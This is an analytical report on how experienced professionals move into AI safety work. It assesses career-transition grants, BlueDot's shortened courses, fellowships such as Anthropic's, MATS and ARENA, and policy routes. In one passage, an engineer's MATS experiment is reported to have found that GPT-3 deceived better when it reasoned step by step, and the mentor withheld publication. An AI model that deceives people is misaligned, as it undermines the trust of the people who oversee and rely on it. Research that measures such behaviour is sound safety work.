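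A grant may also change how someone uses their time. A person living on savings might take the first job offered or study in the evenings for two years, while a grant lets them attempt a harder project or accept an unpaid internship. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer who moved into AI governance with two Open Philanthropy grants, said that without the second he would probably have had to take other work to finance his PhD.

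The two current funders handle the problem differently. Coefficient Giving may reject a promising applicant who has found equivalent money elsewhere. This prevents it from duplicating another funder's grant but does not rule out applicants who would otherwise have used their savings. BlueDot asks what the money would change, and accepts an earlier start or a more ambitious plan as an answer. Both depend largely on what applicants tell them, and applicants have a reason to say that the grant would make a big difference.

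Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would give better evidence. A year after making its decisions, a funder could contact the people who narrowly missed a grant and see how many had moved into the field anyway. The Long-Term Future Fund had a particularly good opportunity to do this in 2023, when it put on hold applications it would otherwise have funded. Those applicants had met its standard and differed from slightly stronger ones mainly in not having the money. BlueDot already asks its recipients for a final report and may follow up later, so it would mainly need to ask rejected applicants the same questions.

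## How were introductory courses shortened, and do short courses work?

Most newcomers take an introductory course before they apply for a grant or a job in AI safety. In 2024 BlueDot's main courses took thirteen weeks, and by the end of that year it was offering one that took five days. At first BlueDot shortened its courses by cutting hours, which meant leaving material out. Later it also fit the same hours into fewer days, which keeps the material but is harder for people with jobs and gives everyone less time to think.

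### The weekly course

The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers often couldn't follow the technical papers and did not return, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo wrote his curriculum to give everyone the same grounding.

Participants in the summer 2021 course read for about two hours a week, then discussed the readings for an hour and a half in groups of about five with a facilitator. The course lasted seven weeks and took about 25 hours, plus about ten more for those who did an optional project. The organisers wanted to give people an overview of the field and some pressure to keep reading, and did not try to train them for a particular job. About half of the participants filled in the feedback form. On average, they reported that the course had made them 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety.

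The course then got longer. In early 2023, BlueDot Impact told applicants that it had eight weeks of reading and a four-week project, at about four hours a week. By 2024, the alignment and governance courses each had four weeks of introductory material, four on the main subject and five for a project, or about 65 hours in total at five hours a week.

BlueDot Impact originally chose the slow format partly to suit professionals. In *Who we are*, it explained that all its courses were part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already.

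### From thirteen weeks to five days

In September 2024 BlueDot suggested splitting the long courses into separate parts. BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* gives several reasons, most of which concern getting people to sign up and stay:

- Applicants could wait up to three months for a course to start, and might lose interest in the meantime.
- Other organisers had found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two short ones.
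- The longer a course lasted, the more likely it was that something would interrupt it. People who had to stop then faced another wait and might have to repeat material.
- Almost two-thirds of the alignment and governance courses overlapped, which bored people who took both.

Recruitment was also expensive. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot spent about £228 on LinkedIn advertising that summer for each applicant it accepted. Only about half of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied. BlueDot did not mention AI timelines or the needs of professionals among its reasons for the change.

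The proposal was for a five-session introduction that anybody could start at any time, with no application and no facilitator. But the five-day course that BlueDot Impact advertised two months later in *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* had expert-led discussions, an application form and 20 places. The content changed less than the format. The first three units of BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* (2025) cover how AI systems work, what people are building and why, and the promise of AI, all of which were in the proposal.

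Five-day courses on particular subjects followed the same pattern. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, which BlueDot Impact ran in early 2025, combined two hours of reading with a 1.5-hour discussion each day. BlueDot put the total at around 15 hours, though five such days add up to 17.5. BlueDot's *AI Governance Fast-Track* had 20 places per round and accepted applications continuously. BlueDot's *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was for people who worked in economics or had studied it at graduate level, and needed no technical background.

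The shorter wait probably mattered as much as the shorter course. For the alignment course, BlueDot closed applications on a Thursday, made its decisions by Friday and started teaching on Monday. An unlucky applicant in 2024 could have waited three months and then studied for three more, while someone who applied in early 2025 could finish in under two weeks. The change saves up to half a year, but only for people who can take their next step straight away. An engineer who finishes in January and then waits until September for a fellowship gains little.

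The five-day alignment course cost BlueDot more per participant than the much longer 2022 course, at about £600 compared with about £440. The comparison isn't exact, because BlueDot had improved the course and started hiring regular facilitators in between.

### The reaction to o3

After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, BlueDot Impact concluded that its courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming". It interviewed more than 50 experts and designed a new set of courses, which it announced in 2025. The new courses follow an approach called defence in depth, in which society relies on several independent safeguards because any one of them may fail. BlueDot listed five kinds of safeguard, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt to AGI.

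BlueDot was arguing for teaching more subjects to more kinds of people. It wanted treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists as well as AI researchers. This argument does not explain the five-day format, which BlueDot had launched the month before OpenAI announced o3.

The new range of courses started with *The Future of AI*, a two-hour introduction for anyone, with no facilitator. After that, most people take BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. It has five units, each with three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion among about eight people. Participants can do one unit a day for five days or one a week for five weeks.

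AGI Strategy takes 25 hours, about as long as the taught part of the 2021 course and ten hours longer than the five-day introduction it followed. The governance course has grown even more. BlueDot Impact listed it at 25 hours in July 2026, but by November its *Frontier AI Governance* gave around 40 hours, over six days or six weeks. Among BlueDot's courses with group discussions, those with the fewest hours date from a fairly brief period around the start of 2025.

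| Course | Length | Hours | Intended for | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, summer 2021 | 7 weeks, plus optional 4-week project | About 25, plus 10 | People interested in AI safety | About two in three applicants accepted |
| Alignment, early 2023 | 8 weeks, plus 4-week project | About 48 | Mainly software engineers and technical students | Application |
| Alignment and governance, 2024 | 13 weeks | About 65 | Skilled people, many with demanding jobs | Application |
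| Intro to Transformative AI, from late 2024 | 5 days | 15 | Capable people in general | Application, 20 places |
| Alignment Fast-Track, early 2025 | 5 days | 15 to 17.5 | Machine-learning engineers, research managers, students | Application, after the introduction or equivalent |
| Governance Fast-Track | 5 days | Not stated | People interested in AI policy | Application, 20 places |
| Economics Fast-Track | 5 days | Not stated | Economists | Application |
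| The Future of AI | Any pace | 2 | Anyone | None |
| AGI Strategy | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 | Professionals, people heading for safety jobs, serious newcomers | Application |
| Frontier AI Governance, November 2026 | 6 days or 6 weeks | About 40 | Technical people, policy professionals, people choosing a next step | Application |

### What changed in the syllabus

The early 2022 syllabus in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* is mostly about technical research. The weekly reading took from one hour to slightly over two. The comparison below is between this syllabus and AGI Strategy as of September 2026.

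| Alignment course, early 2022 | Closest match in AGI Strategy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Introduction to machine learning (optional) | No separate unit |
| Week 1: What AGI is and when it might arrive | Units 1 and 2: the race to AGI and what drives AI progress |
| Week 2: How an AI might acquire harmful goals | Part of unit 3, on loss of control |
| Week 3: How misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe | Unit 3, which adds authoritarianism and biological misuse |
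| Week 4: Training AI on human behaviour and feedback | Part of unit 4, on the technical challenge |
| Week 5: Breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check | Part of unit 4, on the technical challenge |
| Week 6: Interpretability and mathematical theories of AI | Part of unit 4, on the technical challenge |
| Week 7: AI governance | The rest of unit 4, on strategies |
| Final project, over about four weeks | Unit 5: choosing a focus and making a plan |

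The biggest cut is to technical methods, which took three of the seven main weeks in 2022 and are now part of one unit. BlueDot moved them to a separate 30-hour course, Technical AI Safety, and made the project a 30-hour course of its own. Taking all three in the recommended order requires about 85 hours, compared with about 48 for the 2023 course, so the full sequence is now longer for future technical researchers. People who don't need the technical part, such as lawyers or security managers, save time because they can stop after 25 hours.

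The new material is mainly about society. In April 2026, participants could choose to study concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. By September, the version in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* had replaced these options with units on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. It also included new material on whether to slow AI development and on objections to the main strategies.

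Participants also spend time deciding what to do next, which the 2022 alignment syllabus left to the final project. As of April 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* allots 35 minutes to choosing a focus, an hour to studying one area in depth and 70 minutes to making a plan. These total 2 hours 45 minutes, about 18% of the 15 hours of individual work. The course also offers two hours of optional advice.

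The governance course already included career advice in 2023. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a copy of that year's syllabus, has 75 minutes of career reading in its eighth week, or about 11% of the core reading time. AGI Strategy's share is similar, at 12%, if the hour of further study is excluded. The difference is that participants in 2023 read lists of career resources, whereas now they write their own plans.

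A microbiologist in Nigeria started the course with a vague idea about preparing for pandemics and finished with a proposal for a mobile laboratory that would sequence samples in rural areas with no disease monitoring. The microbiologist reported that nobody in biosecurity had shown any interest in it. A participant on the old course might have finished with a piece of research, which takes longer to produce than a plan but gives employers much stronger evidence of ability. That evidence is useful to someone whose previous work was in another field.

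### Was the short format meant for professionals?

BlueDot's AGI Strategy course is intended partly for experts in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills. But BlueDot recommends the five-day version to "people who can clear a week and want to move fast", and the five-week version to people with other commitments, so the slower version is still the obvious choice for most people in full-time work.

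The short courses of early 2025 were a partial exception. BlueDot told applicants they could take the alignment course alongside full-time work, with discussions in the evening or at the weekend. Three and a half hours a day after work is possible for a week, though probably not for someone with young children. The intensive version of AGI Strategy takes five hours a day, which almost certainly means taking time off work.

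An effective altruism organiser who had fitted four weekly sessions into a single week also advised aiming the intensive format at students rather than professionals. Students have free weeks before term and in the holidays, while people with jobs find it easier to spare two hours a week for a month. The intensive version cost slightly less per outstanding participant, at about $71 compared with $79, but this was based on only eight outstanding people in one format and six in the other.

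Organisers made a similar choice for busy senior people, cutting the hours but keeping the weekly schedule. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* advertises a version of BlueDot's course for officials such as municipal planners. They attend a 90-minute session and do two hours of preparation each week for five weeks, about 17.5 hours in total.

The five-day format therefore contributed to fast absorption, although it was not designed for mid-career recruits. It helps those who are between jobs, can take leave or have already decided to resign. Recipients of BlueDot career-transition grants can also use it, since they have to be available full-time anyway.

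### Who finishes, and what they learn

In the summer of 2021, about 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. One of BlueDot's founders later estimated from memory that 75 to 80% of participants completed the course, meaning that they attended all eight discussions, and compared this with about 20% for large open online courses. Attendance records suggest that the founder's estimate was too high for at least some rounds. Jones found that 71% attended the eighth session of the March 2024 course and 67% attended the eighth session of the June course, so at most those shares attended every session.

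The June course had an extra session, and Jones thought the added week had probably lowered attendance. A four-point difference between two groups could have many causes, so this is modest support for shorter courses. But half of the June participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. BlueDot had given them templates, kept them in the same groups and asked them to set weekly goals. Better support may keep people involved as much as a shorter timetable does.

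BlueDot does not seem to have published completion rates for its five-day courses. Fewer people probably drop out over a week than over three months, but someone who falls ill for two days misses 40% of the course and has no time to catch up. Jones also reported that BlueDot often underestimated how long the technical readings took, and that several people found the session on interpretability very hard. Participants who have another session the next day probably don't have time to reread a difficult paper, as they would with a week between sessions.

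Jones's review also contains the best argument for giving experienced people a short course. He thought BlueDot did very well at giving participants knowledge of the field and "okay, but not excellent" at building their motivation and skills. The skills he meant were critical thinking, clear writing and judging which research ideas are good, which many hiring managers had told BlueDot that applicants lacked. A founder of BlueDot similarly said that an undergraduate who lacks the necessary skills at the start of a course will still lack them at the end.

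Experienced recruits often have the skills already and lack only context, so a 25-hour course could provide most of the preparation they need for a first job in the field. This supports sending professionals on introductory courses, but it doesn't favor the five-day version, since a five-week course would serve them just as well.

### Evidence from intensive college courses

Education researchers have compared short and long courses more carefully than BlueDot has. In *Fast Track to Success*, Matheny, Dell and colleagues (2025) studied about three million course enrolments at Tennessee's 13 public community colleges between 2015 and 2023. They compared courses lasting six to eight weeks with 14- to 16-week versions that covered a semester's worth of material. In their main analysis, they compared the same student's results in both formats, adjusting for differences between subjects, colleges,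 terms and online or in-person teaching.

| Outcome | Semester-length course | Estimated change in a shorter course |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 77.1% | +4.9 percentage points |
| Failed | 15.9% | −1.7 points |
| Withdrew | 6.5% | −3.2 points |
| Average grade, out of 4 | 2.39 | +0.24 |

Withdrawals fell by about half, which is a large drop, but grades improved by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Self-selection is less of a problem than in BlueDot's figures because students mostly chose courses by subject and timetable, and some only discovered that a course was short after it had started.

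Grades may have improved partly because marking became easier, since teachers told the researchers that they had adapted their grading to the shorter timetable. Students and teachers also worried about how much students would remember. Results in the next course in a sequence are one check on this, because students have to use what they learned. *New Evidence and Next-Generation Questions on Shortened Course Formats*, a review by the education charity Ascendium, reports early findings from Virginia and Tennessee which suggest that students from shortened courses do as well as others or better in the next course. According to the review, researchers still need to test directly what students learned.

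These results support shorter courses in general but are weak evidence for a five-day course. Tennessee's shortest courses lasted six weeks, longer than the slow version of AGI Strategy. Colleges also roughly halved the length of a course, whereas BlueDot's intensive format compresses five weeks into five days. Community college students were working for grades and credits, while BlueDot's participants can leave without penalty.

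The spacing effect is a more specific reason to doubt the five-day version. In many experiments, people have remembered material for longer when they spread their study over time than when they did it all at once. The five-day version spaces out study a little, because participants sleep between sessions and return to related ideas the next day. But a gap of a day is probably less helpful than a gap of a week to someone who will need the material a year later.

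How much people forget after an intensive course depends on how soon they use the material. An engineer who starts a safety job the following month has little time to forget the ideas before using them every day. A policy adviser who returns to an unrelated post may remember little by the time a relevant vacancy appears. The intensive version is therefore a better choice for people who already have relevant work arranged.

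### What happened to the class of 2022

The most detailed evidence on careers comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in May 2024. The organisers received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it used online searches and a survey to count how many were working on AI safety more or less full-time, and found 123, or 36% (BlueDot reported 37%).

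BlueDot did not credit the course with all 105 of the new people. It divided them into two groups:

- 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot thought the course had helped them find good jobs sooner and do those jobs better.
- 20 had planned another career or had made no career plans. BlueDot thought most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course.

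The estimate of 20 is much more cautious than the headline figure but may still be too high. These people had applied for a course on AI alignment, so they were already curious about it. ChatGPT came out between their applications and BlueDot's survey, and many people became interested in AI safety during those years without taking a course. BlueDot also used more information for the second count than for the first, which could have exaggerated the increase.

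On the other hand, the course was cheap. At £440 each, 342 places cost about £150,000. If 20 people changed career because of the course, each change cost about £7,500, and if only five did, each cost about £30,000. Even £30,000 is far below the cost per additional person in the earlier example of career-transition grants. But many of these people probably also needed a fellowship, a grant or further study. Crediting each programme in full for the same career change would make the cost per change look too low.

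As with the grants, rejected applicants would have made a useful comparison, and BlueDot had 108 of them from 2022. They were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would probably have overstated the course's effect. But if 25% of them had entered the field without a place on the course, it could hardly have been responsible for most of the 36%.

The study also provides little evidence about short courses, because the 2022 participants took the weekly version. BlueDot believes its later courses are better, and it has improved the materials and the recruitment of facilitators. But participants in a five-day course spend much less time with their group, and many people in the 2021 and 2024 rounds valued the relationships they formed in their groups. If contacts matter more than readings for finding a job, results from the long course may not apply to the short one.

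### Do 25% of graduates find impactful roles?

BlueDot's current headline figure is more impressive and much harder to check. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The page did not define an impactful role or explain who was counted. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, had recorded the claim by March, writing that graduates "report" landing these roles. The figure may therefore come from a survey, in which case graduates who had found such roles were probably more likely to reply.

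BlueDot gave a similar figure earlier, in 2025, when it wrote that about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained, or 20%, were in high-impact jobs. That count would include anyone who already had such a job before taking a course. It also has no time limit, so it can't be the source of a six-month rate.

The 25% is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. On the same home page, BlueDot says it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be most of the field. In *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact says "100s" of the people it has trained work on making AI go well, which suggests fewer than one in ten.

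BlueDot's 25% figure may have an innocent explanation. "Impactful roles" may include jobs in biosecurity, fellowships or government posts that only touch on AI. The figure may apply to recent graduates, or only to people who finished a course and answered a survey. Any of these would make it less useful to an engineer estimating the chance of getting a job in AI safety. Until BlueDot publishes its method, the 2022 study is the better guide.

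Even a well-documented 25% would not show which format works better. People who can free a whole week are more likely to be between jobs or to have decided to leave one, so they would probably find new roles sooner whichever version they took. BlueDot could avoid this problem by asking applicants to AGI Strategy whether they could take either version and randomly assigning those who could. After six months, it could compare two similar groups who had studied the same material at different speeds.

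It would also need to record how many years each person had worked. Neither the 25% figure nor the 2022 study separates a student who took an internship from an engineer who left a senior job, so the published results don't show whether a place on the course does more good when it goes to an experienced professional.

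## How do experienced engineers and scientists get into technical work?

An introductory course can cover what AI safety researchers work on, but it doesn't prepare an engineer to do the research. People who want to go further usually apply directly for jobs, spend several weeks on intensive technical training, or join a fellowship in which a researcher supervises their first project. They seem to learn the basic material within a couple of months but often take much longer to find a job.

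### Which skills carry over

Software engineers have a head start because much of the technical work is writing and running code. IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer* reproduces an advertisement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI wanted people who could write production-quality code, knew Python and worked well with others. It listed cybersecurity expertise as a bonus and did not ask for machine learning. Employers also told MATS that technical staff need to find their way around large codebases quickly, which engineers practise in industry but students seldom do.

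Most engineers still have to learn how modern AI works. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide by someone who now helps to teach BlueDot's courses, recommends learning PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, as well as linear algebra and how transformers, the design behind language models, work. Deco, who had written software in Swift, a language used for iPhone apps, wrote in *Deco's Quick takes* that these subjects felt like "an entirely different universe".

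Machine-learning researchers already know this material, so they mainly need to learn which risks matter and which research might reduce them. Many software engineers need to learn that too. One wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had introduced them to whole areas of the field, including threat models and ways of evaluating AI systems.

Security specialists can often keep working on security. For example, fellows in an Anthropic research programme built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. Scientists from other quantitative fields may know less about software but more about experiments. Some participants in ARENA, a technical training programme in London, wanted more guidance on using baselines and statistical significance when testing AI models, which many epidemiologists and physicists have used for years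 in their own work.

Learning to judge which research is worth doing takes longer than learning any of these skills, and experience in another industry provides only some of that judgement.

### Applying directly for jobs

According to AISI's *Careers*, applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. But some jobs require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. Advertised pay has ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension contribution of about 29% of base salary.

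In November 2026 the same page said there were no open technical roles, although it listed a vacancy for a workplace technology engineer. Two vacancies that were more relevant had closed that summer: AISI's *Research Engineer*, for work on AI's effects on society, and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. An engineer who wants to work at AISI may therefore have to wait for a suitable job. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, recommended working there in *Reflections on AISI* to people earlier in their careers, who could learn from its research leaders. He also invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job.

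AI companies are harder to join directly. They mostly fill product jobs internally, so outsiders have a better chance in safety research, especially if they specialise in something like testing language models. Some employers told MATS that they would like to use four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. A trial would help an engineer whose referees are unknown in the field, but many people with jobs would have to take leave or resign to do one.

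### Fellowships as a way in

The Anthropic Fellows Program works much like a longer trial. Fellows spend four months on a research project under an Anthropic mentor and usually try to publish the result. Anthropic does not require a PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning, and says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python skills as the main technical requirement for the January 2027 cohort, which has separate tracks for safety, security and three other areas.

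The programme pays well for a fellowship. Anthropic offered fellows in the May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, reported the same figure when Anthropic was recruiting for the autumn. Over 17 weeks that comes to about $65,000, slightly more than BlueDot's average career-transition grant. An engineer on $180,000 a year would lose no pay during the fellowship but would have no guarantee of a job afterwards.

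More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic advertisement put the figure at over 40% for the first cohort. The rate probably fell as the programme grew, but the number of people hired almost certainly rose. These figures are some of the best placement evidence for any technical route, because they count permanent jobs at a named employer. They do not show how well the programme works for people from other careers, since Anthropic does not separate them from recent graduates. People can apply without experience, but this does not show that many of those who do are accepted.

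OpenAI has started a similar program, a fellowship for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. It is too early to know what the fellows will do next.

MATS is open to people at all career stages and began running three cohorts a year in 2026. Its 12-week summer programme offered a $15,000 stipend ($1,250 a week), plus housing and meals. Free housing is worth much less to someone still paying a mortgage at home than to a student.

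About 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but some of them may not have jobs with an employer in the field. MATS found that 61% of the fellows who stayed for an extension to one 2024 programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Independent research can be valuable, but it is a poor substitute for a salaried job for someone with children to support. None of these figures separates fellows who had earlier careers from those who came straight from university.

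### Intensive technical training

ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend one week on transformers and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), one on reinforcement learning, and one on evaluating language models. They finish with a week-long project. They mostly program in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby, in an office they share with several AI safety organisations.

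ARENA has no single target profile, but applicants need to program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They complete a form, a coding test and an interview. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and food, but offers no stipend. Its ninth round was due to run from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places.

Participants in the two previous rounds had quite different backgrounds. In January 2026, seven of the 29 participants had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and ARENA wrote that a large proportion were "mid-career software engineers". But most were in their mid-twenties to early thirties, so "mid-career" often meant a few years in a first profession. In the round that began in May, only four of 26 had a year's experience as professional engineers, while twelve had or were pursuing doctorates. ARENA said it had drawn more heavily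 on academics and people already working on AI safety.

Almost everyone who starts ARENA finishes it. In the May round, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Participants' average confidence in evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 6.0. These are self-ratings, so they are only a rough guide to what participants could do.

The employment results are much weaker. At the end of the May round, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the programme began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a result of attending ARENA. ARENA called these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had yet been hired. At the end of the January round, four participants were in hiring processes, one of them as a result of attending ARENA. Both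 surveys took place on the last day, so they miss jobs that participants found later. ARENA is probably best thought of as preparation for a fellowship or a job search.

Engineers who can't leave work for five weeks have a part-time option in some cities. TARA teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in Asia, Australia and New Zealand. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants studied about three and a half hours a week outside these sessions. On average, they estimated a 42% chance that they would have finished the curriculum alone.

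Nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is encouraging for a course people can take without quitting their jobs, but the sample is tiny and many fellowships last only a few months. If TARA lost touch mainly with people who left the field, the rate among all 2025 graduates is lower than 60%.

### Reaching professors and senior researchers

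Most of these programmes wait for people to apply. Arkose instead emailed experienced machine-learning researchers, many of whom had published at the field's main conferences, and invited them to a video call. Staff explained the risks from advanced AI, discussed research related to the person's own work, and suggested jobs, funding or people to meet. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and very few people had more than one.

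This approach is appealing because a professor who changes direction may bring students and a laboratory along, which could ease the field's shortage of supervisors. Arkose's aim for each call was modest. It considered it a great outcome if a senior researcher got involved one to three months sooner.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people. About half gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. If each of them started one month sooner, the field gained about ten years of experienced researchers' time. But a call that only prompted someone to read a paper could count as accelerating their involvement, and people tend to be polite right after a friendly conversation. Arkose also surveyed people after six months and found that they had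 taken concrete steps, but it kept individual cases private.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. It had asked for $200,000, which along with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls, or $250 to $670 of new money per call. Arkose reported that several funders had said it was close to their standard, but it received little explanation for the rejections. It guessed that funders worried clumsy outreach would put senior people off. Only 2.3% of the people it contacted responded, so any such harm would have affected a much larger group than the one it helped.

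Arkose closed just as other organisations were putting more emphasis on experienced recruits. One reader thought no other group was doing the work Arkose did. Some of 80,000 Hours' direct approaches may now reach similar people, but its advisers cover a much wider range of careers.

### One engineer's path, month by month

Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, described moving into AI safety in unusual detail in *Reflections on my 5 month alignment upskilling grant* and *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. Bailey had a computer science degree from a little-known university, three and a half years of experience, some of it at Amazon, and almost no background in machine learning. The dates below are approximate.

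| Month | Date | What Bailey did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Early 2022 | Took half of an online deep-learning course in spare time |
| 1–6 | July to December 2022 | Studied for about 20 hours a week on a Long-Term Future Fund grant worth 75% of salary; took AGI Safety Fundamentals; won a place at MATS |
| 7–8 | January and February 2023 | Worked on language models at MATS in Berkeley, but finished little |
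| 9 to about 12 | Spring 2023 | Switched to interpretability; applied to MATS again and gave up during a two-week trial project |
| About 12–17 | Second half of 2023 | Worked on an interpretability project with six months of new funding |
| About 18 | End of 2023 | Reached a late stage at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, but did not get the job; accepted one at the UK government's AI taskforce, now AISI |
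| 19 onwards | Early 2024 | Moved to London |

The process took about a year and a half, and Bailey spent much of it on work that turned out to be a poor fit. Bailey had left evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, because it was unclear how the results would reduce risk. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, governments began to pay attention, and the case for evaluations became much stronger. Bailey eventually returned to evaluations, at an organization that hadn't existed when Bailey started studying, so no one could have planned training around that job.

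Bailey also spent too long on mathematics. Bailey originally planned to take a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, which proved unnecessary, and at MATS again tried to catch up with colleagues who had mathematics degrees. The interpretability project went better once Bailey stopped trying to lead the research and took on engineering tasks that the main researcher, Joseph Bloom, had been putting off. Bloom may have been better at engineering too, but each task Bailey finished gave Bloom more time for research.

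Bailey did useful work well before getting a job. While waiting for a project at MATS, Bailey and another fellow spent a day or two testing whether GPT-3 became better at deception if it reasoned step by step, and found that it did. Their mentor, Owain Evans, asked them not to publish because the result might help people build more capable AI. Apollo Research later showed an improved version of the work at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

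### How long it usually takes

No programme seems to have published the median time between a newcomer's first step and their first job. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells people to expect about a year of study and job hunting. Bailey took about 18 months, and many people take longer.

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a senior software developer who, in early 2022, allowed six months to move into technical AI safety work. Two years later the developer was still working independently, despite having taken part in both ARENA and MATS. Part of the reason was that the developer emigrated during the war in Ukraine and struggled to read research papers quickly in English. But the developer also spent 453 hours on a single project over most of a year, and thought the later months had added little. Another project, an evaluation that took about three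 weeks, won a bounty from AISI.

The Anthropic fellowship is probably the fastest well-documented route. Someone who applied by the October 2026 deadline could start in January, finish in about May and then join the company, roughly seven months after applying. Only a minority of fellows join the company, and many applicants presumably never become fellows. The one year of training in the earlier worked example is therefore achievable for an experienced engineer, but it looks optimistic as an average if it includes the job search.

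### What AI coding tools have changed

AI tools can explain unfamiliar code and write much of it, so they ought to make retraining faster. There is little sign of this in ARENA's figures. In both of its early 2026 rounds, ARENA asked participants how many weeks they would have needed to learn the material equally well on their own:

| Subject | January round | May round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 1.6 | 2.6 |
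| Transformers and interpretability | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluating language models | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The estimate for interpretability was 3.5 weeks in the round before these, so it fell twice in a row, possibly in part because of better tools. The total barely changed, but the comparison is rough. The May group included fewer software engineers and started with less confidence in most subjects, which could have hidden a real improvement. Motivation may also matter more than speed. One participant in the May round told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

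Training and hiring have only partly adapted to AI coding tools. Agentic coding, in which an AI carries out a whole programming task, was among the topics that ARENA's participants most often asked it to add. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that applicants to ARENA and MATS often still have to write good code without AI in interviews, even though people now use language models for coding all the time. An engineer who has relied on these tools for two years may have to practise coding without them to get in.

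The tools have probably done more to change the work available to newcomers. Bailey became useful in 2023 by clearing a researcher's backlog of small engineering tasks, many of which a researcher in 2026 could give to an AI agent. The managers MATS interviewed expected this shift to favour experienced people, but it favours them only in the areas where they have experience. Someone with fifteen years in software can see that an AI agent has written a fragile data pipeline, but may not notice that the experiment using the pipeline has no proper baseline.

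## How do policy professionals, managers and operations staff get in?

An engineer who wants technical work can show an employer code or a finished experiment. Much of what makes managers and policy professionals useful, such as knowing how a government department works or how to run a growing charity, can't be shown in a portfolio. They learn these things over years, and a course can't shorten that by much. How much they also need to know about AI safety depends on the job.

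Knowledge of government institutions is hard to teach because agencies' responsibilities change quickly. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order and a memorandum that gave AI security work to many federal agencies. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering such work, tries to map which agencies got which tasks. The Treasury had done very little on AI policy six months earlier, yet the order put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The National Security Council, traditionally a hub for work across departments, got no role in the order. A guide like this goes out of date within months. People who have worked in several departments can ask former colleagues what has changed, instead of waiting for the next guide as newcomers must.

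A security clearance is another advantage that people can't get from a course. Intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, and getting one can take a year or more, which is as long as the experienced recruit's training in the earlier worked example. An analyst who already holds a clearance can therefore start much sooner than an equally able one who doesn't. Some relevant work is unclassified, including some at the Treasury and the Department of Energy, so people without a clearance can still work in government, though they have fewer jobs to choose from.

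### Placements in government and think tanks

Horizon, the non-profit that published the guide, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon pays their salaries, and the host supervises their work. Some of the agencies with important tasks under the June order have only a few people working on AI, so one more can noticeably expand what they do.

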